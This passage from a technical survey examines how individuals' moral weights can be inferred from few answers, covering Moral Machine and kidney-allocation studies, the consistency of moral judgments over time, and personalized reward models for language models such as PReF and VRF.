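Each person using the Moral Machine gives far fewer answers than its dilemmas have features. In each dilemma, a driverless car can stay on course or swerve, and each choice kills a different group. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of characters, such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor or a dog. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and pedestrians may be crossing on a green or a red light. By October 2017, over three million people had given more than 30 million answers.

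Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, fitted a separate set of 23 feature weights for each of 1.3 million visitors, who had answered an average of about 14 questions each. When there are more features than answers, maximum likelihood usually has no finite best estimate, for the reasons given earlier. The researchers acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for accurate individual models.

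In simulations by Noothigattu and colleagues, the combined estimated weights of 20 people picked the same winner from five options as their true weights did 84% of the time with 30 answers per person, and 92% with 100. Errors in individual weights can cancel out in such a vote, so these figures don't show how accurately the weights predict one person's choices. For individual choices, they cite a study by Lee and colleagues of people involved in distributing donated food. Many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, and the models of individual participants predicted about 90% of their choices.

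Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tried to compensate for the small number of Moral Machine answers from each person in two ways. They first replaced the characters with 18 abstract features. The value a person places on saving a female doctor, for example, is the sum of their weights on being female and being a doctor. Answers about one character then provide information about others who share a feature.

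They also used a hierarchical model, whose group distribution includes correlations between weights. If people who put a high weight on infants also tend to put a high weight on pregnancy, a person's answers about infants help estimate their weight on pregnancy, even if they have seen no dilemma involving pregnancy.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues sampled groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 people from 10,000 visitors. They fitted it to each person's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

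- One set of weights on the original characters, shared by the whole group
- One set of weights on the 18 abstract features, also shared
- Separate weights on the 18 features for each person, with no information from anyone else

The researchers describe how accuracy changed with group size, but they plot the accuracies without listing the figures. The two shared models improved as the group grew, because 128 people provide 1,024 judgments for estimating one set of weights, while four people provide only 32. The isolated individual models did not improve, since each still had only eight judgments for 18 weights. The hierarchical model kept improving as the group grew.

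Comparing the hierarchical model with the shared weights on the same 18 features shows roughly how much knowledge of the person improved the predictions, and comparing it with the isolated models shows how much knowledge of the group did. The two gains overlap and can't be added together, because the group data also help the researcher interpret the person's own answers.

In a sample of 1,727 US visitors, people generally answered faster when the model predicted their choice with more certainty. The researchers had not used response times to fit the model, so this suggests that its predictions reflected which dilemmas people found difficult.

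### How much comes from knowing the person

Accuracies from these studies aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and measures differ.

| Study | Answers per person used for fitting | Quantities estimated per person | Result on other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | 23 | 3 scores | 65% typical probability |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | 20 | Decision tree or neural network | 77% or 82% correct |
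| Cousins and colleagues | 70% of answers | 4 or 5 weights | 90% or 89% correct |
| Over and Greenberg | Most of about 130 ratings | Up to 15 weights | Median R² of 0.47 |
| Kim and colleagues | 8 | 18 weights | Better with larger groups |

Only Kim and colleagues compared individual predictions with those from a group's shared weights. The high accuracies in the other studies could therefore come largely from views that most people share.

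The difference can be small. Suppose five features each favor one patient or the other at random. As in the shrinkage example, the weights vary across the population with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and each answer is as informative as possible.

| What the researcher knows | Choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| The population's average weights | 67% |
| The person's own 8 answers | 66% |
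| The population distribution and the person's 8 answers | 69% |
| The population distribution and 60 of the person's answers | 73% |
| The person's true weights | 74% |

Most of the improvement over guessing comes from the population average. Adding eight of the person's own answers raises accuracy by only two percentage points, but even perfect knowledge of the person's weights would raise it by only seven, because the person's answers are noisy. A small gain over the population average can therefore be a substantial part of the gain that is possible.

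A person's own answers improve predictions more when people disagree more. If half the population favored patients with a feature and half opposed them equally strongly, the average weight on that feature would be zero and wouldn't help predict anyone's choices. The electricity customers Revelt and Train studied were closer to this case, and using their earlier choices improved the predictions considerably.

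Overall accuracy can also obscure how well a model predicts the choices of people with unusual views. Suppose someone agrees with the majority on 83 of 100 questions. A model that always predicts the majority's choice gets those 83 right and the other 17 wrong. A personal model might get 75 of the 83 and 10 of the 17 right, or 85 in total. Its accuracy is only two percentage points higher, but it correctly predicts most of the choices on which this person disagrees with the majority.

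## Whether people answer moral dilemmas consistently

Inferring a person's weights assumes that the person has stable weights, at least for the length of the questionnaire. One way to test this is to ask the same question again later. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 questions per session. Every session included the same six cases, with the patients and features reordered to make the cases harder to recognize. The researchers analyzed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 people in a first study with four features and 52 in a second with five.

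Response stability here means the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. In the second study, stability was about 99% for three cases on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% for three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

These percentages make people look more consistent than they are. Given how much stability varied from person to person, an average of 86% means that two of a person's answers to the same controversial question differ about a fifth of the time. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who tossed a coin each time would average about 59% over 20 repetitions, because chance would usually lead them to choose one patient more often than the other.

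Accidental clicks explain little of this. In the second study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time.

People also change their answers to other kinds of dilemmas. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. They rated six such dilemmas, then rated them again about a week later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. In the footbridge dilemma, 10% of people moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other, and in a dilemma about gas, 20% did. Those who switched sides in the gas dilemma moved by 3.4 points on average, so they were not just wavering around the midpoint.

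### Comparing whole sessions

Repeated questions test only a few cases. Boerstler and colleagues compared a person's whole pattern of choices by fitting a separate model to each session and checking how often two models predicted the same choice across all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. They used logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | Agreement, random forests | Agreement, logistic regression |
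| --- | --- | --- |
| Two sessions of the same person | 80% | 83% |
| Two sessions of a simulated, perfectly consistent person | 89% | 89% |
| Two different people | 73% | 78% |

The simulated person always followed one rule. They gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, looked at elderly dependents only if the waiting times were equal, and went on to the other features only if there was still a tie. Even so, the random forests' predictions differed between sessions on 11% of pairs, because each session of 60 answers leaves different parts of the rule undetermined. For real people the figure was 20%, so short sessions alone could account for a little over half of the disagreement, and the other nine percentage points are the evidence of inconsistency.

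The size of that remainder depends on the simulated rule. This rule is fairly easy to learn because waiting time alone decides three quarters of random pairs. A perfectly consistent person who balanced all five features might be harder to learn about from 60 answers, in which case the right benchmark for that person would be below 89%.

Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. However, the simulated person had fixed weights and answered without noise, and someone with fixed weights and noisy answers would also produce a gap. A simulated person with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise would be a better benchmark for detecting change.

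The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others (80% against 73%). But to compare different people, they fitted each person's model to all of that person's sessions, which gave those models several times as much data as the ones used to compare people with themselves. Comparing single sessions from different people would probably give a figure below 73%, so the true difference is likely to be larger.

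### Close calls

People changed their answers most often when they valued the two patients about equally. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and used them to calculate how differently that person valued the two patients in each repeated case. Among the controversial cases, larger differences went with more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43. They first scaled everyone's weights to the same length, so the correlation does not arise simply because consistent people have larger fitted weights.

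The logit model predicts this pattern even if a person's weights never change. If two options differ in value by 0.5, the person would give the same answer on two occasions 53% of the time, compared with 79% for a difference of 2 and 99% for a difference of 5.

Two other explanations, that people lose track when patients differ in many ways and that they answer too fast, fit the data less well. Patients differed on all five features in the three controversial cases, but they also did in one of the cases with 99% stability. Average stability was 92% among answers that took at least nine seconds, compared with 93% overall. In the controversial cases, people took up to 4.6 seconds longer on average to give answers that went against their usual choice. This fits the drift-diffusion model, in which near-ties take longer to decide.

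Boerstler and colleagues worry that difficult cases are both the least stable and the most informative about how a person decides. Under the logit model, both are true because answers to difficult cases are hard to predict, so they change more often and each one provides more information. A researcher who dropped the unstable questions would therefore lose most of the information.

Some people may be indifferent in these cases and choose different patients on different days without changing their approach. A questionnaire that lets them report indecision would show this indifference more directly.

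### Whether one ordering can explain all the answers

Economists use revealed-preference tests to check whether a person's answers to different questions fit together, meaning that a single ranking of the options could explain all of their choices. Repeating the same question does not show this. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave such a test to 1,745 US adults. In their dilemma, a country can end a war sooner by bombing civilians, which saves soldiers on both sides. Participants said which outcome felt morally right in 21 scenarios that varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian sacrificed.

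Here is an example of inconsistent answers to two of the scenarios. Each pair of numbers gives the civilians spared and the soldiers saved, in millions.

| Soldiers at risk | Available outcomes | Outcome chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 million | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| 7 million | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |

In the first scenario, the person chooses (0, 6) when (1, 4) is available. Since (1, 4) saves more soldiers than (1, 3) and spares as many civilians, the person must rank (0, 6) above (1, 3). In the second scenario, they choose (1, 3) when (0, 7) is available. Since (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), they must rank (1, 3) above (0, 6), so no single ranking allows both choices.

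The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such contradictions, including those that appear only through a chain of choices. It assumes that saving more people of either kind is always better. Without some assumption like this, indifference between all outcomes could explain any choices.

A participant could violate GARP up to 152 times in the 21 scenarios. The table shows results for the version of the story in which the civilians opposed the war and the army drafted the soldiers by force.

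| Source of the answers | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who made compromise choices | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Random choices | About 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Answers drawn from different participants | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent participants with one answer changed at random | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The test almost always detects random answers. It also detects simulated people whose answer to each scenario comes from a randomly chosen participant. These simulated people respond to the number of lives at stake just as participants do on average, but have no ranking of their own.

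Anyone who follows a simple extreme rule, such as never sacrificing a civilian, passes the test automatically. Across two versions of the story, 367 participants passed this way by making the same extreme choice every time. People who chose compromises, such as sparing some civilians and saving some soldiers, provide stronger evidence of consistency, because choosing compromises at random would usually lead to contradictions.

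These results are compatible with the instability in the kidney studies. Even after a random change to one answer, 39% of consistent participants had no violations, and switching between two outcomes that feel almost equally right should cause violations less often than a random change. Participants also completed the survey in about 15 minutes, so the test does not show whether they would rank the outcomes the same way a week later.

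### Consistent people without fixed weights

A person can pass the GARP test without having a fixed tradeoff ratio. Suppose someone values a civilian as much as two soldiers and adds up lives with those weights. If each civilian death saves three soldiers, every additional death is worth it, so this person sacrifices as many civilians as possible. If each death saves only one and a half soldiers, they sacrifice none. Someone who decides this way never prefers a compromise to both extremes. But 71% of participants chose a compromise in at least one version of the story.

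Guzmán and colleagues fitted a curved formula to the average answers instead. When the two groups have equal weight, the formula values an extra civilian at roughly

√(soldiers saved/civilians spared)

soldiers. If the number of soldiers saved is four times the number of civilians spared, one more civilian is worth two soldiers, and if the numbers are equal, one civilian is worth one soldier. A researcher who offered only the two extremes would have no direct sign of this curvature.

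The tradeoff also depended on how the scenarios described the two groups. Each participant answered the 21 scenarios once in the version described above and once in a version where either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. In the fitted formula, at equal numbers of survivors, a civilian is worth about 1.3 soldiers when neither group was willing, 2.1 when the soldiers had volunteered and 1.0 when the civilians had supported the war.

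About 78% of participants gave different answers in the two versions, but 92% of these people had seven or fewer violations within each version. Guzmán and colleagues infer that people construct a temporary ranking for each situation. People may instead have lasting values that take willingness into account. Either way, a researcher who left willingness out of the analysis would mistake a coherent response to the story for inconsistency.

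The psychologist Joshua Greene disputes what the study shows about the mind. His theory attributes moral conflict to a clash between emotion and reasoning, and he replied that the theory does not rule out compromises. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) answers that the theory cannot explain compromises that also satisfy the axioms of rational choice. A researcher can infer a ranking from consistent answers without settling this dispute about how people reach their judgments.

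### Noisy answers and uncertain preferences

The GARP test used one answer per scenario. A second kind of test uses how often a person chooses each option to check whether their choices are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested three versions of transitivity on 28 individuals.

In the *weak utility model*, each person has one fixed ranking and picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time. A stricter version allows only a low rate of error. In the *random utility model*, the person's ranking varies from one occasion to the next but is always transitive.

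Suppose someone picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Under the weak utility model, they must pick A over C at least 50% of the time. Under the random utility model, the minimum is 40%, because they must rank A above B and B above C at the same time on at least 40% of occasions. A strict model that allows, say, 10% errors can't account for either 70% rate.

All 28 people's choices were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model, while the strict utility model performed poorly. The random utility model did best in a statistical comparison that accounted for how wide a range of choices each model allows. People's moral preferences therefore seem to be orderly but uncertain.

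Passing the two looser tests is weak evidence that a person has strong values. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would satisfy both models, because every probability would be 50%. Adding options makes the weak utility model harder to satisfy, though the coin-tosser still does. With three options, three quarters of all possible combinations of choice probabilities satisfy it, compared with 12% with five options.

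The logit model satisfies the conditions of both looser models, so these results are not evidence against it. But if rankings vary because the weights vary, adaptive questioning may lose most of its advantage, as it did in the 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues.

### Real change or noise

These tests don't show whether a person who answers differently a week later has changed their mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 questions about allocating kidneys, with eight features per patient. When a case was repeated, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case.

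The researchers found that people's answers were less stable in cases that were difficult according to their own weights. They take this and similar links as evidence that instability is not just random noise. The link with difficulty does not support that conclusion, because a logit model with fixed weights and purely random disturbances predicts the same link.

The time between sessions provides a better test of whether people change. Agreement between the fitted models fell as the gap grew. If people had fixed weights and a constant amount of noise, agreement would not depend on the gap, so this suggests some real change. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the length of the gap explains very little of the difference between sessions.

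Keswani and colleagues then divided people into four groups, according to whether their answers to repeated cases, and separately their fitted models, were more or less stable than the median.

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but used more features at first |
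| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, whose importance kept shifting |

The last group appears to have been changing its priorities, and the researchers report that its total shift in feature importance rose strongly over the sessions. This total adds up the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can never fall. It would rise even for someone with fixed weights, because an estimate from 60 answers varies a little each time.

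The researchers trained a neural network on each person's answers from one session and used it to predict their answers in later sessions. Networks trained on the first session mispredicted about 24% of answers at the start of the next session for people in the last group, compared with 14% for people in the first group. In the last group, the error rate rose by only about 0.8 percentage points each time the number of questions since training doubled. For networks trained on other sessions, the increase was between 0.2 and 1.6 points.

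Gradual change therefore accounts for only a small part of the errors in the least stable group. Most of the difference between the groups had already appeared by the next session. It could come from random error, from temporary changes such as mood, or from decision rules that are harder to learn.

Comparing people's answers to repeated cases within a session and across days would help separate momentary noise from day-to-day change. If people contradict themselves as often within a session as between sessions, the cause is probably momentary noise. If they are consistent within each session but not between sessions, something changes from day to day. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated case twice per session, so their data could support this comparison.

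### When more questions help

With momentary noise, more answers improve the estimate no matter when the person gives them. If weights vary from day to day around a fixed average, the number of days the answers cover also matters. Suppose a weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the error from noise is 2/√n for n answers, the smallest possible in the earlier calculation. If a person gives 600 answers in one day, the typical error in the estimate of the average weight is 0.22. Spreading the same 600 answers over ten days reduces it to 0.10.

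If a person's values are changing permanently, including old answers can make an estimate of their current values less accurate. The table shows the typical error in a person's estimated current weight when a researcher averages the estimates from the most recent sessions, each with 60 answers.

| Sessions averaged | Weight stays fixed | Weight rises by 0.1 per session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
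| 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Every extra session helps if the weight is fixed, but if the weight is rising, averaging three sessions is best, and averaging ten is worse than using only the latest one. A researcher who knew the rate of change could include it in the model and use the older answers too.

Researchers will find it hard to tell which column applies to a particular person. Suppose someone's weight on dependents doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 between two sessions. With 60 answers per session, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of at least 0.37, so a change of 0.5 could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that size at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need at least 250 answers before the change and 250 after it.

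Even when a researcher can detect that a person's answers have changed, the later answers may not be the better guide to what that person values. Many people in the study by Keswani and colleagues came to rely more on a single feature. Their later answers are the better guide if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier answers are better if they had grown tired and stopped weighing everything. The choices could look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

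Some evidence counts against assuming that people usually have a reason when they change their moral judgments. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared answers to sacrificial dilemmas with answers to two questionnaires about general moral views and found that all three were similarly stable. The changes that did occur could not easily be explained by people reconsidering their judgments in light of reasons.

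## Personalizing language models from a few answers

Few users of an AI assistant would answer 60 questions about their values, let alone repeat them over several days. Recent methods therefore try to adapt a language model to a new user with only 5 to 20 comparisons. In each comparison, the user picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

Developers already train language models on comparisons like these, but they usually pool everyone's answers. They fit a *reward model*, which gives higher scores to the responses people tend to pick, and then train the language model to write high-scoring responses. As Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, a single reward model satisfies neither a user who prefers formal responses nor one who prefers casual ones.

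### Learning the features along with the weights

PReF, a method that Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, uses the same kind of weighted sum as the kidney models. The difference is that nobody lists the features in advance. PReF learns a small number J of *base reward functions* from many users' comparisons, and then gives each user a weight on each function:

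user's score for a response = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_J f_J

A neural network computes each f from the prompt and the response. The functions are the same for everyone, and only the weights differ between users. The chance that a user picks one response over another follows the logit choice model.

PReF had two forerunners in 2024. Variational preference learning (VPL) condenses a user's earlier choices into a short list of numbers that the reward model uses. PAL, an ideal-point model, represents each user as a point in an abstract space and gives higher scores to responses closer to that point.

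PReF learns the base functions from a table of answers with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. With 1,000 users and 1,000 pairs, the table has a million cells. If there are six base functions, six weights for each user and six score differences for each pair, 12,000 numbers in total, give the choice probability in every cell. PReF first estimates these numbers roughly with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few patterns. It then adjusts the functions and weights together to make the observed answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

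For a new user, the functions are already fixed, so PReF has only about six weights to estimate. After each answer, it asks about the pair of responses whose score difference is most uncertain. Suppose there are two base functions, and a user has answered ten questions in which the responses differed by one unit on the first function and not at all on the second. If the user was nearly indifferent each time, the answers provide 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 units of information about the first weight. If the penalty on large weights adds one unit for each weight, the uncertainty is 1/√3.5 = 0.53 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The next question should therefore compare responses that differ on the second function, and PReF has a language model generate a suitable pair. With questions chosen this way, 15 answers worked as well as more than 40 answers to random questions.

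### Results with simulated and real users

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF mostly on simulated users. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users with two traits each, such as a preference for concise responses. The other dataset was based on PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' responses in conversations that often involved values. PReF needs different people to rate the same responses, which PRISM's participants did not do, so the researchers had a language model add simulated judgments.

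AUC measures how well a model's scores separate pairs in which a user prefers the first response from pairs in which they prefer the second. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF's AUC was 10% to 15% higher than that of a single reward model for everyone. A separate reward model for each user did poorly because it couldn't learn anything from other users, and needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF.

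On the users with assigned traits, PReF scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. VPL scored 78% after five answers but leveled off at 80%, and PAL reached only 61%. Shenfeld and colleagues call these scores AUC in one place and win rates in another. A *win rate* is the share of comparisons where the judge prefers the personalized response to the default one, so 50% means no improvement.

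In a small study of PReF, 28 volunteers each compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned from each volunteer's first 15 choices. In the other 15 comparisons, one response came from GPT-4o, and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

This is the best evidence that PReF works for real people, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adapting to each person's preferences. The volunteers never compared their adapted response with one adapted to somebody else or to the average user. If the adaptation often made changes that nearly everyone liked, it could beat GPT-4o without learning much about the individual.

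Another test compared PReF with asking people what they want. PRISM's participants had already written instructions for how a language model should behave toward them. Responses that followed these instructions had a win rate of 62%, compared with 77% for PReF after five answers and 80% after ten. However, a language model judged which responses won, and language models had also supplied many of the answers used for training, so the gap might be smaller with real people.

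### Tracking uncertainty about the user

PReF settles on a single set of weights for each user, even after very few answers. Variational reward factorization (VRF), the method Lee and colleagues propose, estimates a range of possible preferences instead. A neural network turns each of the user's comparisons into a position in a shared space of preferences, along with a variance that shows how unclear the evidence is. VRF then averages the positions, giving clearer evidence more influence. For example, if one comparison puts a user at 1 with a variance of 1, and another puts them at 4 with a variance of 2, the combined position is

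(1/1 + 4/2)/(1/1 + 1/2) = 2

and the combined variance is 0.67. Each base function has its own position and variance in this space, and the user gets more weight on the functions that match theirs more closely. VRF also makes less confident predictions when the functions that matter to a user disagree about a pair of responses.

The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the choices of new users. LoRe is a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues that resembles PReF but doesn't allow negative weights.

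| Method | Simulated users, 9 answers each | Summaries of Reddit posts, 50 answers each | PRISM, about 10 answers each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model for everyone | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

VRF outperforms a single reward model by 4.6 percentage points for simulated users, but by only 2.0 and 1.4 points for real people. The simulated users are also unusually easy to predict, because they always choose between the best and worst of eight responses, as scored by their assigned weights.

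The older personalized methods did worse than a single reward model on new simulated users. PReF did worst, at 81.1%, although it reached 94.4% for users whose 45 answers were in its training data. One possible reason is that its penalty pulls a new user's weights toward zero. Pulling them toward the population average instead would start from the preferences that most users share. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a method closer to this. It learns starting weights along with the base functions, then adjusts those weights in one or a few small steps to fit a new user's answers.

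VRF's probabilities were also closer to the observed frequencies on PRISM, differing by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the single reward model. An assistant could use such probabilities to decide when to ask the user instead of guessing.

### How much comes from knowing the user

VRF and the single reward model are also trained differently, so comparing their accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of what VRF learned about each person. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's training rule with the ordinary one, its accuracy on new PRISM users fell to 58.1%, below that of the single reward model.

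In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) test the personal part directly. They split each user's weights into two parts:

user's weights = shared weights + personal deviation

Setting every deviation to zero leaves one reward model for everyone, so any loss of accuracy shows how much the deviations contributed. A test on Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries, used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. With the deviations, the model correctly predicted about 67% of held-out choices. Removing them changed this by less than 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points.

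They then fitted the shared part to 140 of these people and tried to adapt it to the other 60.

| Answers from the new user | Shared weights only | Shared weights plus personal deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting to the individual never helped, and with few answers it seemed to do slight harm. It showed no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

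The researchers tested whether their method could detect personal preferences by using preferences they had planted themselves. For simulated users with conflicting tastes, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for shared weights. The researchers also added an artificial signal to the PRISM data that half the users liked and half disliked. With about 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences between people, but real differences may be weaker or may take a form that a weighted sum of these features can't represent.

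Eldagla and colleagues also traced the high accuracy published for LoRe to an error in its code. The code put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected response but not the chosen one, so the model could predict choices from the formatting alone. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

### Why the weights have no fixed meaning

Even when personal weights improve predictions, nobody can read them directly as moral priorities. Suppose a method learned two base functions from choices between kidney patients. They might be years gained and number of dependents, but they could also be two mixtures of these features:

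f₁ = years + 5 × dependents

f₂ = years − 5 × dependents

The table shows two people's weights under each version.

| | Values years and dependents | Values only years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on years | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on dependents | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight on f₁ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Weight on f₂ | 0 | 0.05 |

Each patient gets the same score in both versions, so the two versions predict the same choices. But with the mixtures, the person who values both features has weight on only one function, and the person who values only years has equal weights on both functions.

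This is the rotation ambiguity, though the change can also stretch or skew the functions. If F lists the base functions and w the weights, then for any invertible matrix R,

w · F = (wR⁻¹) · (RF)

With six base functions, R contains 36 numbers that the choices can't determine. PReF's penalty on large weights doesn't determine R either, because a rotation leaves the length of the weight vector unchanged. LoRe and VRF require each user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, which rules out many alternatives but not all.

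The total score doesn't depend on which version the method learns, so a researcher can still recover a tradeoff by changing one attribute of an option at a time. Adding a dependent raises f₁ by 5 and lowers f₂ by 5. For the first person in the table, this raises the total score by 0.1 × 5 − 0 × 5 = 0.5, the same as before. Changing only one attribute is easy with kidney patients, but it is hard to make a chatbot's response more honest without also changing its tone or length.

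Researchers sometimes try to name the learned functions. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the responses that scored highest and lowest on each function and label the difference, for example "Informal vs. Formal". Eldagla and colleagues compared their shared weights with directions that represent named concepts. To find each direction, they had a language model write pairs of responses that differed on the concept, but the direction depended on which model wrote the pairs. For repetition, the directions from two models pointed partly in opposite ways (cosine similarity −0.25). In one set of concepts, the directions for "safety" and "values" were nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.98), so it was hard to tell a weight on one from a weight on the other.

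Even the combined direction of the shared weights, which rotation doesn't affect, can vary a lot with little effect on predictions. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 people into two groups and fitted shared weights to each. The two directions were about 68 degrees apart, yet the first group's weights predicted the second group's choices only 0.2 percentage points less accurately than the second group's own weights did.

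### Predicting moral answers from earlier ones

Most of these tests concern the style and content of chatbot responses. PRISM includes conversations about values, but someone may prefer a response about euthanasia because it is clearer, regardless of its moral position. More direct evidence comes from tests that put a person's earlier moral answers in a language model's prompt and have it predict later ones. These tests don't change the model's weights.

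*Who Gets the Kidney?* ran such a test on the same 132 people whose choices it predicted with decision trees and small neural networks. Eight language models predicted 20 of each person's choices between patients, first with no information about the person and then after seeing 20 of that person's earlier choices.

| Model | No earlier choices | 20 earlier choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 64% |
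| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 54% |
| Average of all eight models | 59% | 58% |

The earlier choices made no difference to the language models' performance on average, although the decision trees and neural networks reached 77% and 82% after training on the same 20 choices. The choices therefore contained useful information that the language models did not use. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

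Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* and found that language models made some use of a person's earlier answers. The test used answers to the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics and economics as well as ethics, rewritten as statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, GPT-4o was given some of the statements the person had chosen and predicted their answers to other questions.

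| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with a demographic description | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 50 of the person's answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer among other people | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7% |

The first 50 answers improved accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, and another 150 added only 2.9. A demographic description was about as useful as 50 answers, and adding it to a person's answers improved accuracy only slightly, by amounts that were not statistically significant. GPT-4o was more accurate on questions about ethical values and norms, where its accuracy rose from 65.5% with no information to 77.8% with 200 answers.

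Overall, though, GPT-4o with 200 of a person's answers was less accurate than predicting the most common answer to each question. The best simple method predicted the most common answer among the people whose other answers were most similar to the person's own. A small language model that Jiang and colleagues trained on other people's answers did about as well, with 73.6% accuracy. As with hierarchical models, other people's answers helped interpret the person's own.

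In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict a person's ratings from their earlier ratings, their demographics, or a *value profile*, a short description of their values that another language model wrote from those earlier ratings. Across four large datasets, the earlier ratings improved predictions most. Profiles written by the best model they tested kept more than 70% of that improvement. Demographics usually helped little, though political affiliation was highly informative about political opinions.

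The value profiles changed the model's predictions of moral judgments in sensible ways. When the profile emphasized individual liberty, the model gave a 92% chance that the person would call refusing a vaccine moral. When the profile emphasized the collective good, the model gave a 94% chance that the person would call refusing immoral. However, the moral dataset treats each value, right or duty as a separate person, so it can't show how well the method predicts an actual person's moral judgments.

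*ExpertIVS* (2026) also finds that demographics add little when a language model already has a detailed written account of someone's values. Demographics may not help even in predicting how a whole group will answer. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum. The share of answers calling an action acceptable differed between GPT models and forum users by an average of 25 percentage points. Having the models answer as people of various ages and genders made the match slightly worse.

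Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values may explain the same ratings, and that the language model may pick one arbitrarily for the value profile. But the profile is in ordinary language, so the person can read and correct it, which they couldn't do with weights on six unnamed functions.

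## When inferred weights carry over to new scenarios

People usually want to apply inferred weights to decisions outside the questionnaire, but most tests check them on more questions of the same kind. For example, Cousins and colleagues tested their kidney models on questions picked at random from the same sessions as the fitting questions. New scenarios can vary other features, change how much a feature matters, or involve considerations the questionnaire left out.

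### When the new cases vary different features

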